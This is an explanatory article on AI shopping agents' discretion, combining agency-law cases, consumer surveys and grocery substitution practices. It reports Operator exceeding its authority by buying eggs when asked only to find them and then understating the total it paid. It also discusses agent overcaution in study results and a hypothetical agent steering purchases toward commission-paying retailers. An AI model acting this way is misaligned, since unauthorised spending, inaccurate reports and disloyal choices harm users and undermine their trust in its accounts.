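# How much discretion an AI shopping agent should have over substitutions and spending

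## What a shopping agent does and where discretion enters

A shopping agent is an AI system that can choose goods and complete or prepare a purchase for a user. With a chatbot that only recommends products, the user directs every step and does the buying. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy Accenture, defines an AI agent as software that acts for a consumer "within set permissions". The user connects some accounts, gives the agent a way to pay, and tells it what to get. Consumer shopping agents can now order groceries, book travel and look for gifts, and some keep working after the user closes the app.

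Few instructions cover everything. "Get milk" leaves open the brand, the size, the shop, and what to do if there is none. An agent's authority is what the user has allowed it to do, in words or by reasonable implication. Its discretion is the range of choices it may make within that authority without asking. People who send a neighbour to the shop rely on the neighbour's discretion, usually without thinking about it, because neighbours mostly know when to decide for themselves and when to call. An AI agent spending a user's money has to make the same judgement.

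### The steps of a purchase

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, arrange an agent's possible actions in steps: recommend an item, shortlist it, add it to the cart, go to checkout, purchase. Instead of moving to a further step, the agent can look up more information, ask the user a question, or stop. The researchers treat an agent as committed once it adds an item to the cart, because it is then acting in the transaction rather than advising. This threshold is early, since the user can still empty the cart without buying anything. It made little difference in their tests, where 97% of commitments reached checkout or purchase.

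Every level of delegation involves choices that the instruction probably left open. To recommend a coffee, the agent has to decide which shops to search and whether "coffee" means the usual brand or the cheapest one. A bad recommendation does little harm, since the user sees it and can ignore it. A shortlist is less transparent because the user never sees the options that the agent dropped. If the agent ranked by price, it might have dropped one that the user would have chosen for its quality.

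When the agent fills the cart, it chooses quantities, sizes and variants, and often finds that an item is unavailable. It can then leave the item out, try another shop, or make a substitution, which means buying a different item, size, brand or variant from the one requested. Checkout involves details that the shopping list didn't cover, such as the delivery slot, the delivery fee, or a ticked box that turns a single purchase into a subscription. The total may also exceed the user's price limit (the most the agent may spend on an item, on an order or over a period) even though each item looked reasonable. After payment, how much a mistake matters depends partly on reversibility, meaning how easily and cheaply the user can cancel the order, return the item or get a refund.

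Many products require a confirmation, which is the user's approval of a particular purchase before the agent makes it. This is a real safeguard, but it comes after the agent has made most of the choices. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), on the personal agent that Meta sells to consumers, gives the example of an order with the correct price but the wrong shoe size. The total looks plausible, so a user who checks only the total will approve the mistake. A confirmation rule therefore limits what the agent can spend alone but leaves it considerable discretion over what goes into the basket.

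Shimizu and colleagues argue that knowing a user's tastes well is not enough to let an agent buy without asking. Suppose a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes, and the agent finds a discounted wide-toed sneaker that suits her very well. Whether it should buy the pair without asking still depends on whether the product information settles how the shoe fits, whether she can return it, how the price compares with what she normally pays, and whether the "low stock" warning is believable. Their notation uses separate functions for suitability and permission, and a high value of the first does not imply a high value of the second. φ(p, u) is a number from 0 to 1 for how well product p suits user u, and π(p, e, u) is the furthest action the agent may properly take without asking, given the evidence e.

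### Overreach and overcaution

An agent with discretion can overreach, committing the user to something they would have wanted to be asked about first. It can also be overcautious, asking or declining when the user would have wanted it to proceed.

In the best-known early case of overreach, Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, according to a February 2025 report by the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, which AARP recounts. The month before, OpenAI had written in *Introducing Operator* that the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order. Overcaution, such as repeatedly notifying a shopper about yoghurt, doesn't make the news.

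Shimizu and colleagues measure overreach and overcaution on a scale with three levels: don't buy (0), confirm first (1) and buy automatically (2). If h is the highest level a person would allow in a given case and a is the level at which the agent acted, overreach is max(0, a − h) and overcaution is max(0, h − a), each averaged over all cases. At most one of them can be above zero in a single case, but an agent can make both errors in the same order, for example by asking about the salt and then buying the wrong cake without asking.

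A blanket rule prevents one kind of error but causes the other. Suppose an order has 30 items, and the user would happily leave 27 to the agent but wants to be asked about 3. An agent that always buys has no overcaution and an average overreach of 3/30, or 0.1. An agent that always asks has no overreach and an average overcaution of 27/30, or 0.9. These averages treat all errors as equally serious, which is why always buying scores nine times better. If one of the three items is a snack for someone with an allergy, buying it without asking could be worse than any number of needless questions. Always asking, however, saves the user little effort, because approving 30 items one by one is not much less work than choosing them.

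Always buying isn't safe either, even when the purchase looks easy. In a study by Shimizu and colleagues, fifteen people judged cases as if they were the shopper. In some cases, everything favoured buying: the item was a good match, returnable, normally priced and in stock, and the information was complete. Of 63 judgements on these cases, 33 called for confirmation first and 4 for not buying at all.

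A user can also set a softer blanket rule through the tone of a standing instruction, which is given once and governs many later purchases. The researchers gave sixteen AI models five such instructions, ranging from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match". Under the cautious wordings, the models held back more than the human judges would have, and as the wording loosened, they bought more than the judges would have. Changing the wording or the model changed how much the agents bought overall, but could not reproduce where a particular person drew the line from case to case. The experiment was small and covered clothes and hotels but not groceries, and the judges worked from a profile on a card with none of their own money at stake. For these reasons, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

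### How buying by agents developed

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, in July 2025, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) included the sample request "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". This request gives the agent a great deal of discretion, because it leaves the agent to choose the menu, quantities, shop and budget.

The next product, OpenAI's Instant Checkout, gave the software almost no discretion over the purchase, because the user picked the item and pressed the button to buy it. Introduced on 29 September 2025, it let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers inside a ChatGPT conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify would follow "soon". Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) describes how the user asked for something, ChatGPT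 recommended products, and the user confirmed the shipping details and paid the merchant from within the app. At launch it handled only one item at a time, according to Gizmodo, so it never had to deal with a basket with three items missing.

The feature lasted about six months, and Modern Retail reported that sales were weak. Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI work, called it "a very temporary moment in time" at an investor conference on 4 March 2026, according to Retail Insight Network. On 24 March, OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had lacked flexibility. OpenAI said merchants would use their own checkouts and ChatGPT would concentrate on helping people find products. Its stated reason concerned what merchants wanted from a checkout, so the episode is weak evidence about whether shoppers will trust an agent's choices.

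In June, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* that the technology consultant Matt Maher had said at an industry panel that customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. Maher blamed security protocols, missing standards and retailers that blocked outside agents.

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when it needs approval, for instance before a purchase. A separate system called Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). By 22 September, Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store, CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reported. When Muse reached Britain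 in November, Meta required separate approval for every purchase, even if the shopper had already connected the store and saved a payment method.

OpenAI responded with Dots on 29 September. Fried (2026) writes in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that the user gives a dot a goal and sets boundaries for what it can do alone. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that dots can make purchases through any accounts the user connects, and that OpenAI now tests its models on everyday tasks such as ordering groceries.

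These agents pursue looser goals than Instant Checkout does, over a longer time and across many shops. A request to find a gift can stay open for days. Even where the user still gives final approval, far more choices now come before it.

### What people say they would delegate

The largest survey on the question is Accenture's, reported by Wright and colleagues. It covered 25,590 people in 16 countries, who answered online between 7 and 22 January 2026. The survey distinguished several degrees of delegation, and the figures for routine household goods (groceries, drugstore items and cleaning products) are close to the overall figures.

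| What the agent does | All purchases | Routine household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out a specific task on instruction | 74% | 74.4% |
| Chooses what to buy within set bounds; the user approves before payment | 32% | 30.8% |
| Chooses and buys by itself within set bounds | 9% | 8.6% |

The rows of the table differ mostly in how much the agent decides. Even the first row includes tasks that cost money, such as reordering goods and renewing subscriptions. The top and bottom figures therefore don't show that three-quarters of consumers want help and one in ten would let an agent spend money, though people often quote them that way. Someone who agrees to a repeat of last week's order is in the first row. If an item is out of stock and the agent chooses and pays for a substitute, that person has moved to the third row without agreeing to anything new.

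Gartner (2026), a research firm, also concluded that consumers want help comparing prices and narrowing choices but want to keep the final decision. In its survey of 846 Americans in late 2025, 54% of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase said they had needed to double-check its accuracy. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which most consumers did not want an agent to complete a transaction on its own.

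These figures are stated intentions, and they come from Accenture, which advises companies on selling through AI agents. Respondents also answered months before Muse or Dots existed. Experience with agents could change their answers, since 31% said that trying one on cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous buying. Muse's popularity does not show that this has happened, because Muse asks before it buys.

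The interviews that accompanied the survey may be more useful than the percentages. One participant in Hong Kong was glad to let an agent buy detergent, bleach and rice, which were "routine and boring", but wanted to choose hotel rooms and airline seats personally. Wright and colleagues think that what people delegate depends more on a purchase's personal meaning than on its difficulty. If so, a shopper can want to delegate some items in a basket and choose others personally.

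### A weekly grocery order

Suppose a household gives its shopping agent the weekly grocery list with the words "$80 limit". The household has to cater for a nut allergy and a birthday on Saturday. While filling the cart, the agent finds that the chopped tomatoes, nut-free cereal bars and birthday cake are out of stock.

These three items need different handling, though they appear on the list as equals. Shops sell several close substitutes for chopped tomatoes, and a wrong guess changes the sauce slightly. They also sell plenty of products similar to nut-free cereal bars, but a wrong guess there could put someone in hospital. The cake is no use on Sunday, and the family may care more about which cake it is than about its price.

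The limit is also unclear. "$80 limit" does not specify whether the delivery fee counts, whether $81.50 would be a breach or close enough, or whether money left over from the missing items may go towards a more expensive cake. The agent could ask, but the user may be in a meeting, so it needs a fallback in case no answer comes in time. Without one, an agent that stops to ask about all three items may still be waiting when the last delivery slot before Saturday fills up.

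## Working out what the user has authorised

For centuries, people have sent others to buy and sell things on instructions as loose as "$80 limit", and some went to court when the result displeased them. The law of agency is largely a record of how judges settled those disputes. It covers relationships in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. It is doubtful that software can be an agent in this legal sense, but the cases are still useful because the judges had to work out what a particular person had allowed, given their words and the situation. A shopping agent has to do the same when there is a gap in its instructions.

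In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers how the rules of agency law apply to AI systems, relying mostly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. The Restatement isn't a statute, but American courts often follow it. English law is much the same on the points that matter here.

### Express and implied authority

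Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to, and that belief rests on what the principal has said or done. A shop's website therefore cannot enlarge the agent's authority. Even if most customers add the extended warranty, that is not evidence that this customer wants one. The belief must also be reasonable, so an agent that sincerely misreads a plain instruction has no actual authority to act on its misreading.

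Authority is express when the principal puts it into words, as in "buy two tins of chopped tomatoes". It is implied when it follows from those words, the circumstances or the principal's past dealings with the agent. Section 2.02 also covers acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. An agent asked to buy tomatoes online may log in, pick a delivery slot and pay an ordinary delivery fee, although the list mentions none of this. Joining the shop's membership scheme to avoid the fee falls outside this authority, even if it would save money this week, because the tomatoes can arrive without it and it commits the user to payments that nobody discussed.

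Implied authority depends largely on custom, as nineteenth-century English cases about horse sales show. An agent told by a horse dealer to sell a horse could also give the buyer a warranty, because that was usual in the trade. A private owner's servant given the same instruction could give a warranty only if he was sent to sell the horse at a fair or public market. The authority that came with the instruction therefore depended on who was selling and where. By the same reasoning, a stockbroker told to sell shares had no authority to sell them on credit, because brokers didn't usually sell shares that way.

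A shopping agent has better evidence of custom than those judges had, since it can often see the user's past orders. "Get the usual milk" is a nearly complete instruction from a household that has bought the same carton for two years, but the agent can hardly act on it for a new user. Other customers' habits are weaker evidence, though they can settle small matters, such as whether people in the user's country tip the driver.

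What the user has authorised also depends on when the agent acts. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that even a detailed and perfectly clear instruction leaves the agent to decide what to do when the time comes. This constrains how an agent can follow standing instructions. Suppose a user set up a monthly coffee order in January and told the agent in June that the doctor had forbidden caffeine. The wording of the order hasn't changed, but the agent can no longer reasonably believe that the user wants the coffee.

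The points above concern the agent and the user. Apparent authority (what a shop may assume about the agent's powers) and ratification (a user's later approval of a purchase that exceeded the agent's authority) are separate matters.

### What an agent owes the principal

Kolt sets out several duties that limit how a human agent uses authority. Under section 8.09, the agent must act only within its actual authority and comply with the principal's lawful instructions. Under section 8.11, the agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts it knows, or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's task. Section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship.

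Courts have held agents liable for disobeying instructions even when disobedience was sensible. In one English case, a solicitor settled a lawsuit that the client had told him not to settle. The solicitor had to pay damages, even though the terms were reasonable, he had acted in good faith, and the barrister on the case had advised settling. Another agent had undertaken to store goods at a particular warehouse but put some of them in a different one, where they were destroyed by a fire. The agent owed their full value, despite not having been careless. On this approach, a shopping agent whose user has ruled out a certain retailer can't buy a kettle there even if the same kettle costs $5 more elsewhere, but it can mention the lower price and ask.

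*Drummond v Wood* shows that literal obedience has limits. The owners of a cargo of wine told a ship's master to sell it if he could get a given sum, and otherwise to leave it with a firm called Prager & Co. When he reached Calcutta, he found no market for the wine, and Prager & Co. had gone bankrupt. The court thought handing the wine to the firm would have been "a gross abuse", and the owners lost their claim against the master.

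This case differs from the warehouse case, although both agents put goods somewhere other than the place the principal had named. Nothing had happened to the warehouse, but the failure of Prager & Co. had destroyed the point of the master's instruction, and he could hardly write home from Calcutta and wait for a reply. The owners' letter had also left him some discretion, so the case isn't a pure example. A shopping agent will sometimes find that an instruction no longer serves its purpose, for instance when the user asks for delivery to an office that turns out to be closed that day. But it will much less often be unable to ask, and it can usually just not buy, whereas the master had to do something with the wine.

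Loyalty saves the principal the most trouble of these duties, though it looks like the vaguest. According to a comment in the Restatement, it relieves principals of having to attach explicit prohibitions to every grant of authority. Someone sending a friend for coffee, for example, doesn't have to tell them not to choose a brand that pays them a commission. Among other things, a loyal agent may not take a material benefit from a transaction made for the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, whom Kolt cites, concludes that an agent may not exploit a gap or an arguable ambiguity in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party unless the principal consents.

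### When an instruction has two meanings

Judges still refer to a sugar order from the 1860s when an instruction is unclear. The House of Lords decided the case, *Ireland v Livingston*, in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, had written to Ireland's firm, commission agents in Mauritius, asking them to ship him 500 tons of sugar. He set a maximum price that had to cover cost, freight and insurance, and added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could find only about 400 tons within the price limit. They bought and shipped it, but Livingston refused to take it.

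Livingston argued that an order for 500 tons with a margin of 50 meant a cargo of between 450 and 550 tons, so 400 was too little. The agents read the letter as an order they could fill in parts as sugar came onto the market at his price, which made 400 tons a proper start. The letter didn't clearly exclude either reading. The Court of Queen's Bench sided with the agents, but the Court of Exchequer Chamber reversed that decision.

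The House of Lords found for the agents. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order can be read in two ways, and the agent acts on one reading in good faith, the principal can't disown the purchase by saying he meant the other. This reasoning didn't depend on whether the agents had understood what Livingston had in mind. Livingston had written the letter and could have made it clearer.

This protects an agent only when the words can have both meanings. In South Africa in 1880, the owners of some meal told their brokers to sell no more than 1,000 sacks, at no less than 27 shillings a sack. The brokers sold 1,500 sacks at 26 shillings and sixpence, and the court let the owners reject the sale. The price was only sixpence too low, but "not less than 27" can't honestly be read to include 26 and a half.

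An instruction that seems to give an agent discretion may also give none. In one case, an agent undertook to sell some stock when the price stood "at 85 or over", and the court held that he had to sell when it reached 85 and could not wait for a higher price. Many people now give shopping agents the same kind of instruction for purchases, such as "buy the headphones when they drop to $150 or less". An agent that sees them at $149 and waits for $130 is speculating on a further drop when the user has already decided to buy.

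*Kinnear v. Powell*, an American dispute about a shipping charter, shows that the rule protects whoever had to read the unclear words. The plaintiff said that the defendants' language had led him to expect one arrangement for unloading cargo at Bombay and Calcutta, and that the charter provided another. The court observed that if he had written the disputed phrase in instructions to the defendants, they would not have been liable for the ambiguity, but they had written it themselves. An AI agent is in the defendants' position whenever it asks for confirmation. If it describes two alternative cakes, asks "shall I go ahead with it?" and gets a "yes", it has created the ambiguity itself and should not pick whichever cake it likes.

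When a user asks to approve purchases first, it can be unclear whether silence counts as approval. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a New York paper manufacturer had appointed agents in Sydney under a document requiring that all contracts "be submitted for approval". The court thought this could reasonably mean that the agents might make provisional contracts, which would bind the company unless it objected. A jury could then treat the company's silence, after a reasonable time, as assent. The dispute was with a customer, not between the company and its agents, and the company was months away by sea, but telling a shopping agent to "run it past me first" leaves the same uncertainty. Most people who say this would be annoyed to learn that not answering counted as a yes, so a product that treats silence as consent should get the user's agreement to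 that in advance.

### When the agent should ask instead

An agent buying sugar in Mauritius for a client in Liverpool would have waited months for a reply to a letter, and someone else would have bought the sugar by then. A shopping agent can message the user's phone and may get an answer within seconds, so it would be odd if the law excused both agents for guessing.

*European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), an English Court of Appeal case, concerned a letter of credit (a bank's undertaking to pay a seller once the seller presents the right documents) for a shipment of cloves. Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted the principle from the sugar case but added that a person relying on it must have acted reasonably. He said that if the ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document and there is time, it may well be right to ask before acting, especially with modern communications.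 Kolt similarly notes that an agent must sometimes seek clarification, and that doing so has drawbacks.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Banque Nationale de Paris* (2001) illustrates the financial risk of guessing what an instruction means. A bank's Dubai branch telexed the terms of a letter of credit to a bank in Singapore. One clause mentioned both "negotiation", under which the Singapore bank could pay the seller at once and reclaim the money later, and "deferred payment", under which the seller had to wait 180 days. The Singapore bank paid out $1,333,466.64 the day it confirmed the credit. Two months later, the Dubai branch discovered that the buyer and the seller had conspired to defraud banks, and it refused to reimburse the payment. The trial judge had found the clause clear enough, but the appeal judges called it "inherently ambiguous". The case had all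 the features that favour asking first: two well-known meanings in one clause, a quick and inexpensive way to ask by telex, and a payment that was hard to get back.

A vague remark by the user is also a poor reason to drop a limit. The House of Lords' *Woodhouse AC Israel Cocoa Ltd SA v Nigerian Produce Marketing Co Ltd* (1972) was about estoppel, which can hold people to statements others have relied on, so it does not directly govern how agents read instructions. But unlike Livingston's case, it puts the risk of vagueness on the listener. Lord Hailsham required a clear and unequivocal statement, and a listener who had misunderstood a less clear one could not rely on it. *Woodhouse* is the closer comparison when a user sets an $80 limit and later says "don't worry too much about the price". The remark might raise the limit, or it might only mean that the agent needn't look for the cheapest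 tomatoes. The limit stands until the agent knows which the user meant.

### A procedure for reading an instruction

These cases can be turned into a procedure that an agent follows before it commits the user to anything.

1. Identify the act that the user requested. "Find", "compare", "reserve" and "buy" authorise different things, and a step beyond the verb needs support from something else the user has said or done.
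2. Work out the purpose. This means asking what the purchase is for and, if possible, when it would stop being any use.
3. List the explicit limits, including amounts, dates, brands, shops and any request to be asked first. They bind the agent even if it thinks it could do better by ignoring them. If events have made a limit pointless, the agent should stop or ask if it can.
4. Add what custom implies, looking at this user's habits first and at how people generally make such purchases second.
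5. See what is still ambiguous. If every sensible reading leads to the same purchase, the agent can go ahead. If the readings lead to different purchases, it should ask, and if it can't get an answer in time, it should take the reading that commits the user to least.

The agent should consider the purpose of a purchase first, because it helps to interpret the user's limits. "By Saturday" is a deadline for a birthday cake, but for a bag of rice it may only be the day the household usually shops. Explicit limits come next and override custom, so if a user has said "no tipping", the agent should not tip on that order, whatever other customers do.

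The last step departs a little from the sugar case, which would excuse an agent for acting in good faith on either reading. That rule is a reasonable way to divide a loss between two merchants afterwards, but it would be too permissive as an instruction to software, because the user wants the agent to find the more likely meaning and not just a defensible one. Taking the smaller commitment is a reasonable default for groceries, most of which the user can still buy tomorrow, but it isn't always right. A user who fails to get the last train ticket home may be worse off than one who pays for the wrong seat.

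### The $31 eggs

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes how OpenAI's Operator came to buy eggs. Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", gave it an address and logged in to several grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the payment cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to see the final price. Operator moved to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, he got an alert about a purchase from a credit card app on his phone.

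| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| A dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

The main error appears at the first step of the procedure, because Fowler had asked Operator to find eggs. The request could be read as an instruction to buy, since "find me some eggs" can mean "get me some eggs" when said to someone on the way to the shop, and Fowler had supplied a delivery address and a way to pay. But both details can be explained without an intention to buy. Operator couldn't work out the delivered price without an address, and it couldn't see the services' prices without logging in. Fowler's only other instruction, about adding eggs to check the final price, also concerned finding information. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* likewise classes the request as a price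 comparison, with no authority to buy.

The task of comparing delivered prices did give Operator some implied authority. Shops often reveal their fees only at checkout, so filling a cart and going as far as the payment page was incidental to the search, but paying was not. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on the general problem that people with delegated power can always use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. Fowler had made it possible for Operator to pay when he let it look at prices, but he had not told it to pay.

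If Fowler had written "buy" instead, the order would still have been bad, because the aim was to get cheap eggs. Operator paid $3 for priority service on eggs that nobody needed urgently. The tip is easier to defend because tipping is customary in the United States, though a careful agent might have mentioned it. The eggs cost more than twice as much as Mercato's. It is less clear whether Mercato would have been cheaper overall, because reaching its $20 minimum took four cartons of a dozen eggs at $5.99 each, or $23.96 before any fees. "Cheapest" could mean the lowest price per dozen or the smallest total bill, and these could favour different sites. The request was therefore ambiguous, as in the sugar example. But Operator could have asked, the answer would have changed the purchase, and nothing suggests that the eggs were about to sell out.

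Operator then told Fowler that the total was $19.68, which was $11.75 too low, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. A human agent has a duty to make a reasonable effort to pass on material facts, and the price of the only item bought is clearly material. If Fowler had relied on Operator's summary instead of his card statement, he would have thought the eggs were expensive but not absurdly so.

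OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. The confirmation rule was already in place, but it worked only if Operator detected that it was about to make a purchase.

### How far the analogy holds

Two somewhat different arguments support applying agency law here. Kolt's begins with the fact that instructions are always incomplete. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, the instruction doesn't name the platform, the permitted transactions or the customers the agent may target, and no one could write out every contingency. Human principals have long had the same difficulty, and the law has developed principles to deal with it. Kolt also suggests training agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, because such agents are more likely to ask.

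Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are warier of the comparison. They treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and leave engineers to choose how to meet it in software. In one of their examples, a user writes "Plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora" with a few words about beaches. The verb "book" gives the agent authority to pay, which Fowler's verb did not, but the instruction sets no budget for what might be the user's largest purchase of the year. An engineer can conclude from the law that the agent has to settle the budget before paying, without deciding whether the agent owes the user anything.

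Kolt differs more from Desai and Riedl about remedies. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work on systems that act very fast and whose decisions nobody can fully interpret, and wants new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl think that ordinary software engineering already deals with some of the dangers, and may do so more effectively than the law disciplines people. They emphasise APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, because the owner of an interface can decide which requests to accept. The egg purchase gives some support to both views. A control outside the model would have stopped a purchase that Operator's own safeguard let through. But Operator clicked through web pages as a human customer would, so it could use the same login to read the prices and to pay.

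Four objections to the analogy deserve an answer, and they don't all do the same amount of damage.

Section 1.04(5) of the Restatement limits principals and agents to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities with the capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. No AI system has that capacity at present, so software is not a legal person. This greatly affects whom a user can sue but has very little bearing on what "find the cheapest eggs" means, because the rules for reading an instruction depend on words, purposes and circumstances, which do not change with the legal status of the reader.

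An AI agent therefore owes no duty that a court could enforce against it, and it has no reason to fear a court. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots don't necessarily care about money. The firm in Mauritius knew it might be left with about 400 tons of sugar if it misread the letter, whereas Operator stood to lose nothing. This objection is serious, because much of the law works by making agents pay for their errors. The duties can still describe how an agent ought to behave, but something else has to make it behave that way, whether training, restrictions on payment or pressure on the company that supplies it.

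The duty to inform raises a related difficulty because it depends on what the agent knows or should know. Kolt points out that what an AI system knows, and whether it reports this accurately, are open scientific questions. For shopping, a designer can mostly avoid them by requiring the agent's report to match the shop's receipt, item by item and fee by fee. The figure of $19.68 fails this test regardless of what Operator believed.

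The objection about loyalty is harder to answer. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but for-profit companies build the most advanced ones, and users may not know where a company's interests conflict with theirs. Suppose a shopping agent's provider earns a commission from some retailers. An instruction such as "get some decent coffee" has dozens of acceptable readings, and an agent that always chose one that paid its provider could defend each purchase. Only the duty of loyalty rules out this practice. The sugar case would not help the user, because each reading would be permissible and good faith is hard to judge in software.

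Loyalty is probably the part of the law most worth building into an agent, and Desai and Riedl find that it is missing from current computer science. They want developers to make fiduciary duties part of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Kolt discusses requiring an agent to tell the user about facts that might create a conflict of interest, and presuming the agent disloyal unless it can explain how its choice served the user. For coffee, the agent might only need to say that the user usually buys this roast and that this was the cheapest bag of that size. If it can't give such a reason without mentioning the commission, it has not been reading the instruction for the user's benefit.

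Agency law also covers delegation. As a rule, a human agent may appoint a subagent only if the principal has shown consent, or in an emergency when the two can't communicate and the agent has to protect the principal's interests. Online grocery shopping regularly involves delegation, because a worker in the shop often picks the order and may have to choose substitutes for items that are out of stock. A user who orders delivery has presumably accepted that someone else will collect the items. But the worker can respect only the limits that reach the shop. If an agent knows about a user's nut allergy but submits only a list of products, the worker won't know to avoid nuts when choosing substitute cereal bars.

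## Choosing a substitute for a missing item

Whether the agent or a shop worker chooses the replacement cereal bars depends on when the original ones ran out. If the shop's website already lists them as unavailable, the agent can search the rest of the range, read the ingredients and choose a replacement. But many supermarkets fill online orders from the same shelves that other customers use, often hours after the customer has paid. An item that the website listed as in stock may be gone by then, and the worker has to substitute something, contact the customer or leave the item out, according to NYU Stern, New York University's business school. The agent then influences the choice mostly through the instructions it left with the order.

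In a late 2025 survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, one in five online grocery shoppers had received a substitute in their latest order, down from 29% a year earlier (*Unknown item in bagging area*). One shopper who wanted Jif lemon juice for pancakes got Cif lemon toilet cleaner.

### How grocers handle missing items

Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, gives customers three options for each item in case it is unavailable. They can name a replacement in advance, take a refund, or ask for the "best match", which the worker picks and the customer can review. Customers who want the best match can also state preferences, such as a similar price, the same brand or gluten-free, according to Instacart's help pages. Walmart's Canadian site also lets customers choose a replacement or mark an item "Don't replace".

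A replacement the user has named may be missing too. On Uber Eats, the merchant can then choose the best match, according to Uber. A user who named a particular nut-free bar could therefore be offered the merchant's guess at a suitable substitute.

A grocer can ask the customer about a substitute while a worker is still collecting the order, but the customer needs to reply quickly. Grocers usually prepare orders only a few hours before dispatch, so slow answers hold up the work (Hoang and Breugelmans, 2022, *Sorry, the product you ordered is out of stock*). Grocers therefore often choose the substitute themselves and let the customer reject it on delivery.

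If the substitute costs less, customers generally pay the lower price. The terms differ more when it costs extra. The British terms below come from *The silliest supermarket substitutions revealed*, Simmonds's article for Which?, and the Canadian ones come from Walmart.

| Grocer | Can customers refuse substitutes in advance? | What they pay for a dearer substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Tesco | Yes | The original item's price |
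| Sainsbury's | Yes | The higher price, with a voucher for the difference |
| Ocado | No, only on the doorstep | The higher price |
| Walmart (Canada) | Yes, item by item | The higher price |

An agent should know these terms before it decides who chooses the substitute. If the tomatoes run out after checkout at Tesco, the household gets the shop's substitute "at no extra cost". If the agent notices before checkout that they are unavailable and adds a more expensive brand itself, the household pays the full price. The Sainsbury's voucher is valid for two months and only for online groceries, so it won't bring this week's bill back under $80.

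All eight British grocers that Simmonds compared let customers hand back an unwanted substitute for a refund, either to the driver or when they collect the order. But customers of Whoosh, Tesco's rapid delivery service, have to accept the goods and phone for a refund, and Tesco doesn't take back chilled or frozen food from people who change their minds after delivery. The right to reject a substitute is therefore most useful to a user who knows about it before the driver leaves.

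Setting preferences in advance is tedious. Baymard, a website usability research firm, watched people order groceries online, and 76% had at least some difficulty with substitutions. Where the site made them choose item by item, some took more than ten minutes. One participant objected to making "17 hypothetical grocery decisions" about products that would probably be in stock. Baymard recommends a single setting for the whole cart that shoppers can change for individual items.

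An agent can set a replacement instruction for each item within seconds, so it has less need of one setting for the whole order. It can mark the cereal bars "refund", name a second choice for the coffee and let the worker choose a replacement for the kitchen roll. But it should check for existing instructions, because Instacart carries them over to future orders. A "best match" that the user chose for biscuits last year may still apply after a child in the household has developed an allergy.

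### What shoppers accept

Hoang and Breugelmans ran the most useful experiment on what makes a good substitute. They had 3,405 British shoppers each buy one type of product in a simulated online shop. Participants listed the products they had bought in the past year, then chose something from a realistic range and picked a delivery slot. The researchers then told them that the item had run out and showed them a substitute, which they could accept or reject. The simulation randomly assigned either the same brand in a different flavour or the same flavour from a different brand.

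The table shows the percentage of substitutes that participants accepted. Each substitute counts once in the comparison of flavour with brand and once in the comparison of familiar with unfamiliar products.

| Product | Same flavour, other brand | Same brand, other flavour | Bought in past year | Not bought in past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | 40.7 | 21.0 | 62.0 | 29.2 |
| Crisps | 64.5 | 34.5 | 81.0 | 49.5 |
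| Frozen pizza | 79.2 | 63.1 | 88.0 | 63.8 |
| Margarine | 55.5 | 65.0 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Ketchup | 54.5 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 55.8 |

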